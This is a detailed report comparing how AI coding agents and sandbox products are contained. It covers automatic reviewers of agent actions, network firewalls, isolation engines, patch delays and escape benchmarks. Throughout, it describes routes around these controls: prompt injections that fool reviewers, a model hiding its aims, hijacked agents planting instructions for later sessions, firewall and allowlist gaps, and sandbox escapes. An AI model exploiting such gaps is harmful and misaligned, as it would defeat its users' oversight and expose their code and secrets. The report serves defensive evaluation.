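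In OpenAI's published settings, the permitted sandbox modes and the network rules are in a requirements file that employees cannot override. Automatic review, credential storage and logging are in an ordinary configuration file. OpenAI may enforce these three through the settings it distributes centrally to its Macs, but it is unclear from the article whether employees could turn them off.

Anyone can copy the settings and test how Codex responds, but outsiders have only OpenAI's statement that its staff work under those settings.

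### Automatic review at the boundary

OpenAI released automatic review in April 2026. When a command needs to leave the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides in the user's place whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer sees the user's messages and the main agent's actions and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy permits them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses actions whose risk is critical.

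After a refusal, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result another way. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. If the review fails or takes too long, the command does not run. The reviewer's policy is public, so outsiders can at least read the rules it is supposed to follow.

Claude Code's auto mode makes a similar decision, but its classifier does not receive the material Claude has read. OpenAI's reviewer receives the results of the agent's actions, which should help it understand what the agent is doing but can also expose it to malicious text from a file or web page.

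A second, more important difference is that Codex's reviewer reviews requests only when they would cross a boundary that the sandbox enforces. Most commands don't need the reviewer's approval because the sandbox limits what they can do. Claude Code has no sandbox by default, so a command that the classifier wrongly approves runs with the user's full rights.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give some numbers missing from OpenAI's article on its settings. They illustrate OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

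| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved, March 2026 | 99.1% approved |
| Artificial cases of overeager actions | 90.3% refused |
| Artificial prompt injections that run remote code, leak secrets or upload data | 99.3% refused |
| Artificial prompt injections of all kinds, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% refused |
| Sessions from a hard monitoring benchmark | At least one action refused in 96.1% |

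The first result measures convenience, in the sense of how rarely the reviewer disagrees with an employee who approved a request. If employees approved dangerous requests out of habit, agreeing with them would still count as a success. The safety results all come from tests, mostly with artificial cases, because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many cases they used, so readers can't calculate how uncertain the percentages are.

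The 99.3% figure also covers only three kinds of prompt injection. With the other kinds included, the reviewer missed nearly one in ten. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement of harm in cases that outsiders cannot see.

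OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's classifier missed 17%, but these rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic used 52 real actions and OpenAI used artificial ones, and either set may have been easier. Both systems count the user's wishes in favour of a risky action, so a deceived employee could mislead either one.

OpenAI's testers, both human and AI, found ways to trick the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

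Their most useful finding for judging OpenAI's settings is that a "sizable minority" of internal users had written themselves a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Codex can write a Python program to do almost anything, so the sandbox was close to optional for these users. One configuration let Codex start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals. Eight days later, OpenAI's article described its carefully limited rules but did not mention these broad ones or whether the company had removed them.

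### Logs that exist and results that OpenAI did not publish

Companies that use Codex can export its logs through OpenTelemetry, the monitoring standard that Cowork also supports. Exporting is off by default, and when a customer enables it, Codex hides the text of users' prompts unless the customer chooses to include it. OpenAI includes the prompts in its own logs. This helps a security team, because the prompt is often the only record of what the employee wanted, but it also means the logs can contain source code and personal information.

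Because local Codex runs commands on the computer's ordinary operating system, a company's endpoint security software can observe them. OpenAI uses this software to detect unusual behaviour, then checks the Codex logs to find out why it happened. An AI agent compares the user's original request with Codex's actions, the approvals and any blocked connections, and gives its analysis to the security team. Cowork's virtual machine made it difficult to combine endpoint monitoring with agent logs in this way. Codex is less isolated from the host than Cowork but easier to monitor, at least when it runs locally.

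OpenAI also uses the logs to measure how often the network sandbox blocks a connection or asks for approval, but it did not publish the block rates. The article also doesn't report how many alerts turned out to be real problems, how often the AI agent misjudged one, or whether Codex had ever caused harm inside the company, so readers can't assume there were no incidents. OpenAI's article has no equivalent to Anthropic's account of an employee who pasted a malicious prompt, which showed outsiders something about how Anthropic's controls fail under pressure.

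### Where the customer has to build the sandbox

OpenAI gives much less protection to businesses that build their own agents with its Agents API. In Codex, OpenAI supplies the sandbox and switches it on. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* instead advises API customers to run agents in isolated environments such as virtual machines, separate users who must not share data, and allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. Customers have to choose the technology and configure it correctly.

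A program called the executor connects the customer's environment to OpenAI's service. It uses a key, which code written by the agent can read. To limit the damage this could cause, OpenAI allows the key only to connect environments. OpenAI clearly tells customers to keep their main API key outside the environment and to send requests to other services through a separate proxy that adds the necessary credentials. Storing a password safely elsewhere does not protect it if the customer then copies it into the agent's environment.

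Anthropic's Managed Agents follow the same principle for credentials, but Anthropic can host the container and run the proxy itself. With OpenAI's Agents API, customers could build a sandbox stronger than Codex's or almost none at all, depending on how careful they are. People who use a product made with the API therefore cannot rely on what OpenAI has published about Codex and would have to ask the company that built the product.

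Even a carefully configured customer firewall cannot control the agent's traffic to every MCP server. Some servers connect to the agent from inside the customer's environment, where the customer can restrict them. Others connect directly to OpenAI's service, so their traffic never passes through the customer's network, and an allowlist there cannot stop the agent from sending them data.

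## Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot: what their documentation states

Google, Anysphere and GitHub also offer coding agents, and most of what they disclose about containment is in their manuals. Gemini CLI is Google's command-line agent, and Cursor is Anysphere's code editor with a built-in agent. Both run commands on the programmer's own computer. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers and delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a person can review before accepting it.

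### Whether Gemini CLI has a sandbox

Published accounts of Gemini CLI's sandboxing differ. The AI Agent Index recorded that sandboxing restricts all of the tool's own tools. *Background and Documentation*, an independent guide, states that sandboxing is off by default. Agent Safehouse's *Gemini CLI*, an outside analysis of the open-source tool, lists built-in sandboxes that use Seatbelt or the container tools Docker and Podman.

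Google's guide, *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, is unclear about whether sandboxing is on by default. It explains how to turn the sandbox on with a command flag, an environment variable or a setting, which implies that it is off by default. But it also explains how to turn off a newer sandbox for individual tools, which suggests that this one is already on.

Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists no default value for the older sandbox and "false" for the newer one, so a fresh installation uses neither. A marker in the page's text indicates that a program generates this list, presumably from the code, which should make it more reliable than a guide updated by hand. A separate table, Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)*, gives the same value for the newer sandbox.

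All three outside accounts therefore have some basis. The Index's entry fits Gemini CLI with the sandbox turned on, the independent guide gives the default setting, and Agent Safehouse describes what the software includes. Docker's own sandbox product for agents can add to the confusion, because it switches off Gemini CLI's sandbox when the agent is already isolated by Docker. A user could then correctly report that Gemini CLI's sandbox was off, even though the agent was still confined.

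| Gemini CLI setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Sandbox around the whole program | Not set |
| Sandbox around individual tools | Off |
| Network access from inside the sandbox | Off |
| Hiding secrets in environment variables | Off |
| Approval prompt before tool calls | On |
| Check that the user trusts a folder | On |

The row on secrets conflicts with another part of the same Google page, which states that Gemini CLI automatically hides likely secrets from the commands it runs. The list of defaults is probably right here too, so users who want this protection would have to turn it on themselves. By default, Gemini CLI relies mostly on approval prompts, and a command the user approves runs with the user's full rights.

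### What Gemini CLI's two sandboxes restrict

The older sandbox, which Google now calls "legacy", confines the whole of Gemini CLI. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, with a default profile that allows writing only in the project folder and a few others but permits broad reading and network access. Google supplies five other profiles, some of which also restrict reading or send traffic through a proxy.

The network is probably open because the harness runs inside the sandbox with the agent's commands. The harness has to reach Google's models, so a complete network block would stop the agent from working.

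The newer sandbox covers only individual tool calls, such as shell commands and file writes, so the harness can keep its network access while a command runs without it. This may be why the settings list shows network access as off even though the default Mac profile allows it. Google does not explain which sandbox that setting controls, so anyone who depends on it would need to test it to find out.

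As in Claude Code and Codex, a process outside this sandbox can loosen it. If a command fails because of a restriction, or seems likely to need more access, Gemini CLI shows the user which folders or network access it is requesting. The user's approval applies only to that run.

Users can also choose a stronger mechanism for the older sandbox. With Docker or Podman, the program runs in a container that can access only the project folder on the host unless the user adds others. Google's guide states that the sandbox has access only to the current project by default, which is true of the containers but not of the Mac profile. On Linux, users can add gVisor, which Google calls the strongest isolation available, but they have to install it and select it by name.

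In *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 coding-agent sandboxes for the security company Pillar Security. They warn that even strong isolation doesn't protect what is inside the sandbox, such as access keys in a project folder.

Google's Windows sandbox for Gemini CLI lowers the integrity labels on the files and folders that the agent needs to change. OpenAI rejected this approach for Codex because other low-integrity processes could then write there too. The lower labels in Gemini CLI also remain after the session ends, so those processes can still write there until the user resets the labels. Few ordinary programs run at low integrity, but some that do, such as parts of web browsers, handle untrusted content. Google documents that the labels remain and how to reset them, but not the risk that other processes could write to the files.

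### From Gemini CLI to Antigravity

On 19 May, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Google would replace Gemini CLI with Antigravity CLI. Gemini CLI stopped working on 18 June for free users and Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Companies with the relevant licences and people who pay for an API key can still use it.

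Most individuals therefore can't learn how Google confines the agent they use now from the details of Gemini CLI's sandbox. Lyalin and Mullen list four features they made sure to keep in Antigravity CLI, and the sandbox isn't one of them. They also don't say whether the new tool's code is public.

Antigravity has a sandbox for terminal commands. *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, a blog post by DeepakNess, quotes Google's description of "kernel-level isolation" with limited access to files and the network. At the time of the post, the sandbox was available only on macOS and was off by default. Another blog post, *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents*, says the agent cannot read anything outside the project folder. This claim is stronger than Google's, and it may not be true, given how much Gemini CLI's default Mac profile lets the agent read.

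### How Cursor chose its mechanisms

Cursor introduced its sandbox on macOS with version 2.0. Its launch post, *Agent Sandboxing*, explains that the company chose to let commands run automatically in a sandbox without network access rather than use more detailed lists of permitted commands. Cursor later added support for Linux and Windows.

Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, describe four options that Cursor considered for macOS:

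- Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program the agent might run. Programs that the agent had written or changed could then have inherited the trust that macOS gives to Cursor.
- Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs.
- Virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory.
- Seatbelt could restrict a command and everything it started, with rules for particular files.

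Cursor chose Seatbelt, although Apple deprecated it in 2016. Cursor writes a new policy when the agent runs, based on the project's settings, any administrator's settings and the user's .cursorignore file, which lists files to hide from the agent.

On Linux, existing open-source sandboxes did not support that file, so Cursor combined Landlock and seccomp itself. Because seccomp cannot filter by file path, Cursor must first find the ignored files and cover them with copies that the sandboxed command can't read or change. This search is the slowest part of the sandbox.

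On Windows, Cursor runs the Linux sandbox inside WSL2. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland found, much as OpenAI did, that most Windows sandboxing tools suit browsers better than general programming. When a user raised a concern about "best-effort" network limits on Windows, Cursor's staff replied in the forum thread *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* that it was on their radar.

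In Cursor's early tests, the agent often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. Cursor then changed the harness to show the model which restriction caused the failure and sometimes suggest requesting permission. Cursor reports that agents recovered much better after the change and scored higher on its internal benchmark. But the agent also more readily asks to leave the sandbox, so the check on those requests matters more.

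Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. They do not explain how they made the comparison. If users chose whether to turn the sandbox on, the two groups may have been doing different work. Like Anthropic's 84% reduction in prompts, the figure measures convenience rather than how much harm the sandbox prevented.

Cursor's other figure is a better guide to how many people the sandbox protected. In February 2026, a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. That share has probably risen, because in May Cursor made a mode that uses the sandbox its recommended default.

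### What a sandboxed Cursor command can reach

The mode is called Auto-review. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, it handles each action in this order:

1. Actions on the user's allowlist run immediately.
2. Other shell commands run in the sandbox if they can work within its limits.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including web fetches, calls to MCP servers and commands that need more access.

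By default, a sandboxed command can read files across the computer and write in the workspace and temporary folders. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* specifies that the folder with the user's SSH keys is always readable under this default. Since 1 October 2026, users have been able to choose a stricter setting that limits reads to the workspace, approved locations and system files that common tools need. Under that setting, a command can still read the list of servers in the SSH folder, but not the keys.

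Some files in the workspace are always read-only, including Git's hooks, the editor's settings and Cursor's configuration. Cursor also protects Claude Code's settings files, presumably because many programmers use both products in the same project. But the agent can write to the folders that contain Cursor's rules, commands and skills, so a hijacked agent could leave instructions there for a later session. That session would run in the same sandbox, but the user might not realise that the instructions came from an attacker.

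Cursor's manual describes network access as "blocked by default, then opened" by the user's network mode, but the default mode already permits nearly 100 domains. Most serve software packages, but the list also includes github.com, gitlab.com and storage services where many unrelated customers keep files. Several of these domains could therefore allow the kind of leak that affected Claude Cowork. Cursor matches only the domain or network address, not the rest of the URL, so a user cannot permit one project on github.com and block the others.

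Cursor users can choose a mode that permits only the domains they list. They can also block particular domains, and a block always takes priority. By default, Cursor blocks private network addresses and the addresses that programs on a cloud server use to get information about that server.

In May 2026, a user tested the list with a command that contacted apache.org, a permitted domain, and Cursor still asked for approval. Cursor's staff reproduced the problem in the thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*. They explained that the list filters traffic inside the sandbox but doesn't affect whether Cursor asks first. The model isn't given the list of domains, so it requests general network permission. The user could not have learned from the list that Cursor would be stricter than expected.

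### Who can lift Cursor's limits

If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent can request to run it again outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, the classifier decides whether to allow this. The classifier is a small model on Cursor's servers (Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Anthropic's Haiku as a fallback). To judge a request, it can read files on the user's computer, such as a script that the command would run. If it blocks an action that the agent still judges to be sensible, the user makes the final decision.

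Cursor warns in its manual that Auto-review "is not a security boundary", because the classifier can allow something the user would have blocked. The manual gives no error rate for this classifier, so users can't compare it with the ones in Claude Code and Codex.

Cursor also has a mode called Run Everything, which uses neither the sandbox nor the classifier. According to Cursor, commands on the allowlist also skip the sandbox, as in Claude Code. Users have found the allowlist confusing. In the forum thread about it, Cursor's staff agreed that the settings screen made the list appear to work in a mode where Cursor ignored it.

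Cursor also reads a sandbox configuration file from the project, and this file takes priority over the user's own. The agent cannot edit the file from inside the sandbox, but somebody else may have written it before the user downloaded the project. The project's file can add permitted domains and writable folders. One documented value turns the sandbox off. Cursor explains how it combines most settings from the two files but does not cover this one, so it is unclear whether a stranger's project could disable the sandbox. A separate check may prevent this.

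Companies can avoid much of this uncertainty because their administrators can restrict the available modes, set the network rules and, on the Enterprise plan, limit what agents read. Neither configuration file can weaken these policies. If a Linux computer's kernel is too old for the sandbox, Cursor requires approval before it runs commands.

These modes apply only to Cursor's local agent. Cursor's Cloud Agents each have a dedicated machine and never ask the user to approve an action.

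### GitHub's firewall for a hosted agent

GitHub's agent runs in GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs, so its commands don't run on the programmer's laptop. The main remaining danger for customers is that the agent could leak the code it works on, and GitHub limits this with a firewall that is on by default. According to GitHub, the firewall always allows connections to the hosts Copilot needs to communicate with GitHub. A recommended allowlist, also on by default, permits connections to sources of software packages, containers and security certificates.

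GitHub documents the firewall's weaknesses on the same page as its settings. The firewall covers only programs the agent starts through its shell tool. It does not cover MCP servers or the setup steps a customer defines, so a malicious package could send data out during setup, as it could in hosted Codex. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may bypass the firewall, and tells customers not to treat it as a complete security solution.

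These warnings are unusually direct for a manual, but they omit a problem with the allowlist. Some permitted services, such as Docker Hub, allow uploads as well as downloads, and GitHub does not explain whether the firewall would stop the agent from sending a customer's code to someone else's account there.

GitHub Copilot customers who add their own destinations can permit a whole domain or only addresses under a particular path, such as one project on a shared package server. This allows more precise rules than Cursor does. A firewall normally has to decrypt web traffic to enforce a rule about paths, and GitHub does not describe how it enforces these rules.

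When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, listing the address and the command responsible. GitHub has done this since at least July 2025, when it announced the first settings page in *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025), which uses the product's earlier name. The warning makes the firewall easy to test and lets reviewers see that the agent tried something unexpected, but a request that bypassed the firewall would produce no warning.

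A repository's administrators can turn off the firewall or add to its allowlist (a repository is a project's code and history). GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced on 3 April that an organisation's administrators could now set the rules for all its repositories and prevent individual repositories from adding destinations. By default, each repository's administrators still make these choices, so an organisation that has not changed that setting may be wrong to assume its firewall is on everywhere. The organisation's additions to the allowlist apply to every repository, and repository administrators cannot remove them, so adding a destination for one team makes it available to all.

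### Manuals, engineering accounts and source code

GitHub's manual explains well what a customer can change, but it gives little detail on how the firewall works or how well it performs. Cursor's engineering article, from February 2026, gives the reasons and measurements that a manual usually lacks, but it describes an older version of the product. Cursor has since changed the default mode and added the stricter setting for reading files, and its manual now mentions Bubblewrap as a fallback on Linux.

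Companies overwrite their manuals. Cursor's page has a short dated list of changes, but a customer who wants to know exactly what an agent could reach six months ago may still need an archived copy.

Gemini CLI's source code is public, so outsiders can use it to answer questions about its sandbox that remain open for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Agent Safehouse analysed both Gemini CLI and Cursor, and its *Cursor Agent* marks some of its description as "inferred" because parts of the product are proprietary. Gemini CLI's sandbox is therefore "inspectable". The other two products' limits are mostly "stated", though users can test many of them.

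Public code doesn't help people who rely on a summary of it, as the disagreement over Gemini CLI's sandbox shows. A company can make a closed product easier to check without releasing its code. When Cursor added network controls in version 2.5, users asked which domains it permitted by default. Cursor added the list to its documentation, so anyone can now see how many domains are exempt from "blocked by default".

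## Measuring five sandbox products from outside

Anyone who can run a sandbox on their own machine can check some of its limits without relying on the developer's manual. In May 2026 Andronchik and Lokhmakov did this for five sandbox products. Their preprint compares how well each product isolates the code inside it from the host, and they published their test programs so others can repeat the measurements.

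### Five products on one server

Each product relies on an engine, the component that isolates the code. Arrakis, e2b and microsandbox run code in microVMs, which are small virtual machines with few simulated devices. Their engines are Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and libkrun, respectively. gVisor, which claude.ai also uses, is both a product and an engine. Daytona runs code in ordinary containers with the runc engine.

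Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested all five on a single physical Linux server with default settings. They used six measures:

- how much of the host's kernel the sandbox exposes
- what sandboxed code can learn about the host
- whether the operator can add further Linux protections
- how many vulnerabilities in the engine are public
- how soon the product adopts fixes
- whether the engine's developers fuzz it, which means feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes

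The first three measures come mainly from running sandboxes, and the other three from public records like code repositories and security advisories. The preprint doesn't rank the products overall, because customers who worry most about escapes would weigh the measures differently from those who worry most about late fixes. But it calls gVisor the strongest of the five on five of the six measures. Its tables don't support this, since gVisor ranks fourth both on what code can learn about the host and on adding protections.

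### The assumed threat and its label

The study assumes that one operator runs hostile code on its own trusted infrastructure, and that the danger is the code escaping to the host. It excludes attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. It also excludes attacks by one customer on another, although separation between customers matters most for a service like claude.ai.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov label this threat "T0.H2.N2" and attribute the label to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools a model can use and whether it can execute code), host (escapes to the computer underneath), and network (connections to other systems). The letters T, H and N presumably stand for these axes.

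The label fits slightly awkwardly because AISI designed the scheme to help evaluators decide how tightly to confine a model during a test, so it describes the isolation rather than the attacker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov say their label means a single operator, actively hostile code and no outgoing network connections, but a single operator has no obvious connection to the tooling axis. Readers are probably better off relying on the written description and ignoring the label.

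Because of its assumption about the network, the study also provides no evidence about AI agents leaking data through a permitted destination, as happened with Claude Cowork.

### Two measures of exposure to the host's kernel

The table shows three of the results. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Product | Kind of sandbox | Different host system calls under a light workload | Kernel features linked to known attacks that code can reach, of 14 | Checks that revealed host details, of 28 |
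|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| e2b | MicroVM | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | Second kernel | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| daytona | Container | 57 | 11 | 10 |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a light workload in each sandbox and recorded which system calls reached the host's kernel. The microVMs used the fewest different calls because their own kernels handle most requests, and daytona used the most because its containers use the host's kernel.

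A light workload uses only a small part of what a sandbox makes available, but a hostile program would look for the rest. The study therefore also checked 14 kernel features that attackers have used before, such as the interfaces for tracing other programs and for loading small programs into the kernel. Arrakis ranks first for system calls but last for reachable features, while gVisor rises from fourth to first.

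The two measures can give different results because the first counts what ordinary work uses and the second counts what a program could use. Arrakis, for example, lets sandboxed code open the interface for creating virtual machines. A program that sorts a spreadsheet would never use that interface, so the first count doesn't include it. gVisor has a low second count because it lacks many Linux features.

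Equal numbers in the second column can also represent different risks. Microsandbox and daytona both score 11, but the features counted for daytona belong to the host's kernel, while those for microsandbox normally belong to the virtual machine's own kernel. An attacker in microsandbox would then still need a flaw in the engine to reach the host. The preprint makes this distinction in discussing kernel vulnerabilities, but states in its summary that the three kinds of sandbox "separate cleanly on every architectural axis". They do for system calls and leaked details, but not for reachable features.

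The count for arrakis also depends on the method. The program that runs its virtual machine has 33 threads (parts that run in parallel), and all except the main thread have a seccomp filter. Checking only the main thread, as in earlier runs, would have given a count of 14 instead of 12.

### Reachable features and exploitable flaws

An attacker who can reach a feature still needs a flaw in it to exploit. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not attempt any escapes. After they found that code running in arrakis could open the virtualization interface, they sent the interface three harmless queries and got real answers, which showed that it was live. They deliberately did not create a virtual machine inside the sandbox. This shows that arrakis exposes more kernel code than it may need to, and they planned to notify its maintainers before publishing.

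A sandbox with little exposure can still have serious flaws. Firecracker, the engine behind e2b, can make only 55 system calls, the tightest filter in the study. Yet both of the vulnerabilities published for it in the two years to May 2026 could let an attacker affect the host. The preprint places both flaws in the part of the kernel that the filter still allows, but its own descriptions suggest they were elsewhere. One flaw let code write into the memory of Firecracker's own program, and the other was in a helper program that could overwrite files on the host. Filtering system calls reduces what an attacker can do with such flaws but doesn't remove them.

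Some researchers instead plant weaknesses in a sandbox and test whether an AI agent can exploit them. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it calls the first benchmark to measure systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Capable models found and exploited several kinds of known weakness, including configuration mistakes and kernel flaws. The benchmark covers only containers, so it has no results for gVisor or the microVMs. Its results show that an agent may well find a flaw if there is one, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov's measures give a rough idea of how many places there are to look.

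### Leaked details and blocked protections

The 28 checks for leaked details compared what sandboxed code could read about the machine with the host's real values. Daytona revealed ten details, including the processor model, the amount of memory and the host's disk serial numbers. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and its model name. These leaks can help an attacker choose an attack or recognise the same machine later, but they don't let the attacker out of the sandbox on their own. Daytona's count can vary slightly, because one of the disk checks gave a different result in an earlier run.

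The paper also examines seven standard Linux protections, such as seccomp, that an operator might want to add around a sandbox. It reports that daytona blocks five of them, four because it starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the usual restrictions. Daytona's engine, runc, supports all seven, so someone who knew only that daytona uses runc would expect a stronger sandbox than customers get.

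This measure is weaker evidence than the others from the live sandboxes because the researchers observed which protections were on by default but mostly inferred from the source code whether an operator could add more. They acknowledge that some of these additions might stop the sandbox from working.

### Fixes that products are slow to adopt

When somebody finds a flaw in an engine, the engine's developers have to fix it, and then each product's developers have to adopt the fixed version. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that adoption causes nearly all the visible delay.

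For Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc, 23 of 24 vulnerabilities were fixed on the day they became public, and the other took 26 days. Same-day fixes don't show that the developers worked quickly, because in coordinated disclosure the finder reports a flaw privately and everyone waits to announce it until the fix is ready. The developers could have had the report for a week or for six months before the announcement.

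gVisor's developers release fixes first and announce the vulnerability later. For four recent flaws, the fix was available between 165 and 458 days before the announcement. The preprint calls this strictly better for operators. That is true of operators who always install the latest version, but anyone who stays on an older version gets no warning for months that an update matters, while attackers can study the fix in gVisor's public code.

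The table shows how the products compared on or around 21 May 2026.

| Product | Version of the engine that customers get | Known fixes missing |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Always the latest | None |
| daytona | Recent, through the default Docker installation | None |
| microsandbox | Updated every one to three months | None known |
| e2b, self-hosted | Unchanged for 399 days | At least one, available for 44 days |
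| e2b, hosted | Not visible to outsiders | Unknown |
| arrakis | Unchanged for more than 471 days | Two, available for 90 days and 7 days |

The preprint summarises this as a lag of between 0 and more than 471 days. The upper figure is for arrakis, which had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor since February 2025 and had skipped 12 releases. It is better evidence that arrakis had no routine for updating its engine than of how long its users had been exposed. For most of that time, arrakis was not missing a fix for any vulnerability in the study's two-year window. The older of the two missing fixes had been available for 90 days, which is still a long time to leave a flaw rated critical unpatched.

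A product's isolation technology did not indicate how up to date the product was. Arrakis, which uses a virtual machine, lacked two important fixes, while daytona, which has the weakest isolation of the five, had every fix for runc.

The result for hosted e2b shows a limit of outside measurement. The company publishes the default version for self-hosting customers, but it may run a different one on its own servers, and customers can't see which. The same problem affects any hosted agent, including claude.ai. An outsider may know that a provider uses gVisor but not which version it runs, and so can't tell which fixes it has.

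Outsiders can also get this measurement wrong. In an earlier version of their analysis, Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed that daytona's users installed runc from Ubuntu's software archive. Ubuntu had decided not to fix three escape vulnerabilities in that package, so daytona seemed permanently exposed. But daytona's instructions tell users to install Docker, which includes a newer runc with the fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov corrected their result after checking the instructions, and it now applies only to people who don't follow them.

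### When no vulnerabilities are public

In the two years to 20 May 2026, developers and researchers published 11 vulnerabilities in the five engines. runc had four, all of which could allow some form of escape. gVisor had three, none of which allowed escape to the host. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had two each, and libkrun, the engine behind microsandbox, had none.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to rank libkrun, although its empty record of published flaws might suggest that it is the safest. Software of that size almost certainly has bugs. The record could be empty because nobody has searched hard, or because the developers fixed flaws without announcing them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think a lack of searching is more likely. They found no sign that libkrun's developers fuzz it and no academic study of its security, and it attracts much less attention than the other engines. On the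 code-hosting site GitHub, about 2,100 people had marked libkrun as a favourite, compared with 34,200 for Firecracker.

A long record is just as hard to interpret, because it may reflect careless programming or years of careful searching. An outsider can learn more from the type of flaw than from the number of flaws. runc's escapes repeatedly involved the way it sets up a container's files, and at least three older vulnerabilities followed the same pattern. This repetition suggests a persistent weakness in the design of containers, which one more isolated bug would not.

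The preprint uses fuzzing as a partial substitute for the vulnerability record. Of the five engines, only gVisor has continuous fuzzing with results on a public website. Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written 18 fuzzing programs for different parts of the engine, but their automated checks only compile these programs and never run them. One of the 18 covers the simulated disk, where a security auditor later found by hand a flaw that could allow a full escape. Running that program might have exposed the flaw earlier. A developer's statement that it has fuzzing tests can therefore be accurate but give outsiders very little evidence of how well the engine has been tested.

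Firecracker has no public fuzzing. The study began with an estimate that fuzzing had found about 60% of Firecracker's vulnerabilities, but nothing in the code repository supported this. Amazon, which develops Firecracker, probably fuzzes it internally. The study counts only public evidence, so its findings are a minimum for each engine.

### How far the results apply to AI agents

The study is a preprint and uses one server with one version of Linux. The products have probably changed since May, particularly the two that were missing fixes, so the patching results need rechecking before anyone relies on them. This is fairly easy to do because the study's code and the exact version used are public.

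A larger limitation is that the study measures isolation engines, not complete agents. It does not test approval prompts, network allowlists or credential protection. Most of the containment failures Anthropic disclosed involved one of these, or settings that took effect too early, and none required an attacker to break the isolation engine. The study also excludes the sandboxes that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use on programmers' own computers, such as Seatbelt and Bubblewrap.

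Andronchik and Lokhmakov planned a second stage to fill part of this gap. It would examine seven more aspects of each product, including default settings, network controls and the handling of secrets, as well as attacks that combine several weaknesses. They warn that the missing data could reverse an overall ranking based on the first stage alone. No second part appears to have come out by early October 2026.

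Outsiders have publicly tested coding agents at least once, at the 2026 hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, where the targets included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Entrants had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, for example through a malicious web page or project, and could not rely on modes that turn off permissions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that entrants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in all three. One entry against Codex won $40,000, and two succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the developers already knew about. Such a contest can prove that a product has a vulnerability, but it gives no rate that customers could use to compare products.

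### Defences tested one at a time

Rashidi reviewed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of the environments agents run in. Five propose or evaluate ways to isolate an agent, and six deal with access control, the rules for which actions an agent may take. Researchers in both groups test their defences against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark.

Two of the papers show why this is a problem. One describes a sandbox that can undo an agent's actions, and reports that it intercepted 100% of high-risk commands. Another describes a system that checks each tool call against a policy, and reports that a strict policy reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. Each result comes from the researchers' own test, so a company choosing between these defences can't tell from the papers which would prevent more harm, or whether using both would add anything.

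Andronchik and Lokhmakov use the same measures to compare five products, but all five are isolation products. A test might answer Rashidi's criticism by giving the same agent the same malicious project three times (with only a sandbox, with only permission rules, and with both) and recording the damage the agent did each time.

The review also covers a study of 1,709 real denylists, which are lists of commands that an agent must not run. The study used a language model to search for ways around each list and tested them in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed. Rashidi rightly complains that none of the isolation papers tested its own defence against such attacks. However, these results may not carry over to a sandbox that restricts files and connections, because such a sandbox doesn't have to recognise a dangerous command by its name. They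 are more relevant to the rules that determine which commands may run outside the sandbox, since those rules often depend on names, as with the OpenAI employees who exempted every command beginning with "python".

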